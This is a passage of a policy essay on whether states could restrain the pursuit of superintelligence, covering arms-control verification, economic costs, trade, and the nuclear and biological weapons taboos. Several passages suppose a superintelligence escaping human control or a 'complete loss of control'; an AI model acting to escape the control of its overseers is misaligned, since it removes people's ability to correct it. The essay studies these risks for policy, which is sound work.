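| Military use is hard to identify | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites after 1970: almost no new treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", because a treaty there needs inspections that governments won't accept.

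They test the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which changed position over time. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first missile limits.

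Weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to restrict. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could spot a Soviet weapon in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had no provisions for verification. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to check such a ban could expose too much sensitive information.

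Civil and military nuclear technology are hard to separate, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspections to spy on their country's nuclear industry. The officials mentioned no wider military risk, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

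AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone because it does badly on each of their tests.

| Test | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same plants make reactor fuel and bomb material | The same chips and similar code serve both uses |
| Conversion | Days to months, depending on the material | Possibly hours, by loading different software |
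| Range of uses | Bombs, power and a few others | Potentially most military and office work |
| What an inspector might learn | Mainly nuclear secrets | Secrets about many weapons and businesses |

The evidence for a dead zone is limited because only five technologies fell into it. One was motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to ban. Another was biotechnology, where states did agree to ban weapons but without a system for checking compliance. That leaves cyber weapons, drones and satellites. Governments may also accept more spying when they are more afraid. If American and Chinese leaders believed superintelligence might escape everyone's control, they might allow inspections they would refuse for satellites.

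Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to limit how other states use AI instead of what AI they possess. For instance, governments could agree not to use AI to attack power grids, and respond to any state that did. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the response would come only after the damage. This approach might work for AI weapons, but a state that fears a rival's superintelligence wants to act before the system exists.

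### Who would pay for a halt?

Even with perfect inspections, a government would have to persuade its own country to accept the economic cost of restraint. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and better models would raise that by 20% each year. If the government allows existing models but bans better ones, the country gives up 20 in the first year and 107 in the fourth, which is more than AI was worth at the start. The true loss would be smaller if firms learned to make better use of the models they had, and Ding expects most of the gains to come from such improvements in use.

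The companies that build AI would bear much of this loss, and they have the money to lobby against restraints. Everyone would share the benefit, a lower risk of war or catastrophe, so few people would campaign as hard for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a great deal at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI companies also make up a large part of American stock indexes, so many people saving for retirement would lose money too.

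Nuclear negotiators had an easier time because they reached their bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1968, when nuclear power supplied very little of the world's electricity. The companies that later built most of the reactors developed under its rules. The chemical industry is a more encouraging precedent for AI, because it was already enormous when states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention still included intrusive inspections, probably in part because it left the companies free to sell nearly everything they made.

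Dependence on AI can also make threats of sabotage more effective. Under the formula used earlier, a state that would gain 100 by winning, lose 100 if its rival won and spend 5 on its project would keep racing unless the chance of sabotage exceeded 97.5%. If sabotage would also destroy data centres whose ordinary business was worth 100, that threshold would fall to 65%. But such sabotage would also harm banks and hospitals, and the state would be more likely to treat it as an act of war.

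### Would an attacker hurt itself?

Taiwan is the clearest case of shared dependence. An industry study in 2021 estimated that the island had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI requires. Other countries have since built factories, but Taiwan remains the main source. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, and that China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States would.

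Some writers call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because they think China won't attack factories it needs. American export controls weaken that shield. If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when the factories stop, while American AI companies lose their main supplier. An attack would still do China severe harm, because it would lose much of its foreign trade and the ordinary chips its factories put into phones and cars. It would also be a poor way to stop an intelligence recursion already under way, because data centres would keep running on the chips they had.

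A Chinese attack on data centres in the United States would leave Taiwan's factories intact, but China could lose its trade with America. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of stopping an American project and, leaving trade aside, would do China 30 units of harm. The strike is worthwhile if China expects the project to do it more than 60 units of harm. If lost trade adds 20 units to the harm from striking, that threshold rises to 100. A government that expected 80 units of harm from the project would now hold back, but one that expected 1,000 would still attack. Trade would restrain covert sabotage even less, because a country that can't identify the saboteur doesn't know whom to stop trading with.

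Research suggests that trade restrains war modestly at best. In the 1990s the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries with more trade relative to their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri measured dependence differently, studied the years from 1870 to 1938, and found that close economic ties went with more disputes. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since countries that expect to fight may trade less. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to allow for this in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Oneal and Russett, with Håvard Hegre, replied in 2010 that trade does promote peace once the model properly accounts for countries' sizes and the distance between them.

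A 2008 study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig may explain some of the disagreement. They found that two countries are less likely to fight when they trade heavily with each other, but more likely when they trade heavily with other countries, which can replace the trade a war would cut off. By this reasoning, the United States and China each have less to lose from a conflict when they build chip factories at home or find new suppliers.

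The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect the trade to continue. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut it off in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later. If China expected to lose foreign chips for good, it would have less reason to protect its remaining trade. Even valuable trade can fail to prevent a war. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war the next year.

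### Restraining only the frontier

Supporters of restraint can reply that nobody has to give up AI in general. Hospitals and banks can keep the models they have, and governments need only restrict the training of the most powerful new ones. A handful of companies train these models in a few very large data centres. The NPT likewise banned bombs and let countries keep their reactors. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would treat advanced chips like uranium and plutonium. An AI treaty might therefore define a significant quantity of chips, though it would have to lower the figure every year as training methods improved.

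The history of rockets gives this reply some support, because it shows that governments can make a technology easier to inspect by changing where they put it. With AI, governments could require companies to train their largest models at registered sites used only for that purpose. Inspectors would then have less reason to enter data centres that served armies or banks. New methods might also reduce the risk of spying. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, which would let inspectors check a company's account of its training while learning little about the model. Nobody has yet tried such a system between rival states.

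The reply is weaker against an intelligence recursion, because that danger comes from running AI as well as training it, and a company could switch its chips overnight from serving customers to doing AI research. By contrast, the IAEA assumes that a state needs at least three months to turn reactor fuel into bomb parts, which gives inspectors time to notice.

A limit on frontier AI would still hurt the largest AI companies, because they are building data centres expecting to sell much better models. It would cost the rest of the economy far less, at least for the first few years, so a government might be able to compensate the losers. But to enforce a ban on recursion, inspectors would have to examine the work of data centres that also serve businesses and armed forces, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of access.

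## Could a taboo on bids for superintelligence form as the nuclear taboo did?

If inspectors can't fully check a ban on intelligence recursion, the ban will last only if governments want to keep it. They might want to if they came to believe that building superintelligence was wrong in itself. Many scholars think a similar belief about using nuclear weapons, the nuclear taboo, has helped prevent nuclear war. That taboo took about 15 years to form, and the United States resisted it for much of that time.

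### How the bomb became a forbidden weapon

In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, explains how attitudes changed. People could see the atomic bomb as a larger version of the air raids that had already burned Tokyo, or compare it to poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the battles of the Second. The comparison with gas worried American officials, and General Groves led a publicity effort to play down evidence of radiation sickness.

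President Truman helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons. He put it under a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1948 a United Nations commission placed atomic, chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union called for a ban on using nuclear weapons; it had little to lose from a ban while the United States had far more of them. Then hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and a protest movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

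In 1953 U.S. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like any others, and Dulles argued in public that small, accurate ones need not cause vast destruction. The campaign failed, and by 1958 Eisenhower was saying that even the new hydrogen bombs were less powerful than world opinion.

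Tannenwald identifies four causes of the taboo: pressure from campaigners, governments' attempts to discredit their rivals' weapons, the consciences of individual leaders, and the habit that formed as years passed without nuclear war. The nuclear stalemate of the 1960s strengthened a tentative taboo that already existed.

### Taboo, tradition or prudence?

A prudent leader decides against using a nuclear weapon because the consequences would be too severe, and might decide differently if they were milder, while a leader who accepts a taboo doesn't weigh the consequences. Non-use alone cannot show which reason a leader had, so Tannenwald looks for cases where using the bomb would have been fairly safe.

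Tannenwald (1999) argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, points out that nobody could have retaliated with nuclear weapons if Britain had used them in the Falklands in 1982, or the United States in the Gulf War of 1991. A small nuclear weapon used on Iraqi troops in the desert might have killed few civilians. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked nuclear powers, as Argentina did when it seized the Falklands, perhaps because they expected the taboo to protect them. Tannenwald claims that the record makes no sense without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it.

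Prudence may explain more of these cases than she allows. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, had his staff study nuclear strikes on the Iraqi army. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging even one division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Conventional bombing was also working.

The political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He thinks leaders hold back largely because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. He calls this restraint a tradition, which a desperate government might break. That fits with several nuclear powers still planning for first use. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo, unlike many others, does not forbid owning the weapons or openly preparing to use them.

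The tradition of not using nuclear weapons grew because leaders passed up many chances to use them, and each refusal made the next one easier. A similar tradition would be hard to build around superintelligence, because a state that could build it might face the choice only once.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested the taboo on the American public. Participants read a news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either nuclear or conventional weapons. When both were equally likely to work, about one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States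 or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 experiment in which two of the same researchers tried to recreate Truman's choice. In the scenario, Iran had started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade and lose another 20,000, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city. Different groups read about different attacks. Some 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 60% also approved of one that would kill two million, or 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved. A summary of the same title from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for security studies, puts support for a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 at 67%. The special aversion to nuclear weapons therefore lowered support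 by only about seven percentage points.

People approve of a president's decision more readily than they would choose it themselves. Preble (2017) explains in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that people on balance preferred an invasion of Iran to killing two million civilians, but not to killing 100,000. Another group could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. In that group, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. Preble suspects a desire for vengeance, since Iran had struck first in the hypothetical scenario.

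Lawfare describes similar results from later experiments in the United States and India, in which 37 to 54% of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country.

None of the imaginary enemies in these experiments had nuclear weapons, and the public does not decide whether to use them. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about leaders, who worried about world opinion and sometimes about their own consciences. The surveys are better evidence that a president who wanted to use the bomb could find public support than that presidents are inclined to use it. They also show that ordinary polls can understate support for nuclear use by not asking people to weigh it against American lives. In 2015 only 46% of Americans thought that bombing Japan had been right, but 60% approved of a similar attack when they had to make that comparison.

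### What made the taboo possible

Most Americans still approved of the bombing of Hiroshima years after they learned what the bomb could do. Fallout from nuclear tests probably did more to turn opinion against the bomb, because it threatened families in peacetime, thousands of miles from any target. A norm against superintelligence might therefore form without a catastrophe, if accidents with weaker AI hurt enough bystanders. But people would have to blame the pursuit of more powerful systems, and they could as easily blame one careless company. If the first disaster were a complete loss of control over a superintelligence, it would be too late for a norm to help.

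Tannenwald stresses that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and then defend it against officials like Dulles, even though it looks natural today. This is encouraging for AI, because governments could decide to treat fully autonomous AI research as a class of its own, even though automation increases gradually up to that point. But campaigners against the bomb could rely on a physical difference. Even the smallest nuclear weapon works by a nuclear reaction and leaves radioactive traces, so nobody would have to argue about whether an explosion was nuclear.

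A nuclear attack also happens at a particular moment, on someone's order, whereas AI research is everyday work. An engineer could contribute to a bid for superintelligence for years without doing anything that felt forbidden.

Campaigners are the easiest part of the nuclear taboo to reproduce, and many people already campaign on AI. Their case is harder to make in one respect, because the anti-nuclear movement asked people to give up weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up the medicines and wealth that AI companies promise. But they could find similar allies. Countries without nuclear weapons used the United Nations to press for restraint, since they had no bombs of their own to give up. Most countries today have no prospect of building superintelligence, so they would also have good reason to stigmatise it.

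### Owning and using

A state could accept the taboo on using nuclear weapons first and still build thousands of them, as both superpowers did while the taboo was taking hold. The equivalent for AI would be a norm against using superintelligence to disarm or overthrow other governments. Such a norm would do little for people who fear losing control of the system, because building and running it would already create that danger. A rival that feared domination would also have to trust the owner to keep a promise it could break without consequences.

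The norm would therefore have to forbid acquisition. One model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets most countries have reactors but not bombs. It has helped change what governments regard as normal. Tannenwald writes that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would get nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology, and that nobody there thinks so now. But the treaty exempts the great powers, which a treaty on superintelligence would have to bind.

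The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer in form to a ban on bids for superintelligence, because it forbids every member, including the superpowers, to develop or stockpile biological weapons. Germs also resemble AI in some ways, since the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons, and a disease might spread back to the country that released it. However, the convention has no inspectors to check that members comply.

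The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Within a few years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, which did secret weapons research behind a civilian front. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

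The stigma against biological weapons did have some effect. Soviet officials lied about their program instead of defending it, and no government today openly claims a right to such weapons. Secrecy would be a greater handicap for an AI project, which at present would have to hide enormous data centres and could not openly recruit or raise money. But this handicap would shrink as training methods improved.

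The ban on biological weapons is a weak precedent because cheating on a superintelligence ban could do much more damage. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead. Many people who want to ban superintelligence think it could be decisive. If a state gains 100 from a ban when its rival complies and loses 20 when the rival cheats, it should join unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 83%. If it would lose 1,000, that threshold falls to 9%. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need far better inspections, or far more trust, than the ban on biological weapons.

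### Is a norm forming?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

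Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this figure. But that poll, from 2023, asked a different question: whether AI threatens humanity's future. 61% said yes. The larger problem is the one Sagan and Valentino found in polls about Hiroshima. People may oppose superintelligence in general but change their minds if they hear that China is about to build it. Their views can also shift with the arguments they see in the press, as CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports for nuclear weapons.

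Some people who build AI also want restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned that such research could take AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The letter is a stronger sign of concern than a poll, because the signatories' jobs depend on the industry. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, which is much less than a prohibition.

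Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

These proposals revive a disagreement from the 1950s, when, as Tannenwald describes, two moral views of the bomb competed. One was that a weapon's morality depends on how people use it, and the other was that the weapon itself is unacceptable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* comes close to the second view, at least until its conditions are met. Amodei treats advanced AI more as Dulles treated small nuclear weapons, as something that responsible people can handle with care. If his view prevails, society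 may get good safety rules but no taboo. However, a compulsory wait would set AI that builds AI apart as a special category, much as Truman's civilian commission did for the bomb, and campaigners could later demand stricter limits.

The two governments whose views matter most, those of the United States and China, have not endorsed a prohibition. In September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, and later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, which sets a condition on building AI but gives no reason to stop. In 2025 the head of the Chinese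 company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

Governments have moved further toward a norm of human control over nuclear launches than toward one against bids for superintelligence. The Arms Control Association sees a growing international consensus on human control. That norm has advantages that a superintelligence norm lacks, because a launch is a single act with a clear threshold and nobody's business depends on automating it. Even so, governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to the norm.

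### Would self-interest do the work?

Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect norms to follow strategic realities, concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

Nuclear history only partly supports the expectation that strategic realities would produce a taboo on bids for superintelligence. The nuclear stalemate helped entrench the taboo after 1962. But in the 1950s, the United States had a strategic reason to treat small nuclear weapons as ordinary, since they were cheap and it had many more than its rival, and a norm against doing so developed anyway. It is also unclear whether the strategic realities of superintelligence would favor a taboo. A government convinced of superintelligence's power might decide that building it first was a patriotic duty.

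Roussel and colleagues give a more exact reason for optimism. In their model, discussed earlier, two states each choose to race or pause depending on how much they fear a catastrophe and how evenly matched they are. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. In the last column, one state would have a 90% chance of winning if both made the same choice.

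| Harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | Two equal states | A clear leader and a follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A norm could make a difference in the middle rows. Between equal states, it could give each a reason to expect the other to pause. With a clear leader and a harm of 3, the follower gains so little by racing that a penalty worth just over 3% of a safe win would deter it, and diplomatic disgrace might be enough. If the follower thought it had only a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about 13% of a safe win.

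The model defines pausing generously and leaves out third countries, which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is mixed. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

The ban on biological weapons is an uncomfortable precedent for the case where the leading AI power pauses and the one behind it races. The United States gave up its biological weapons program first. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own program. The prospect of disgrace did not deter Soviet leaders, who had good reason to think they could avoid it by lying.
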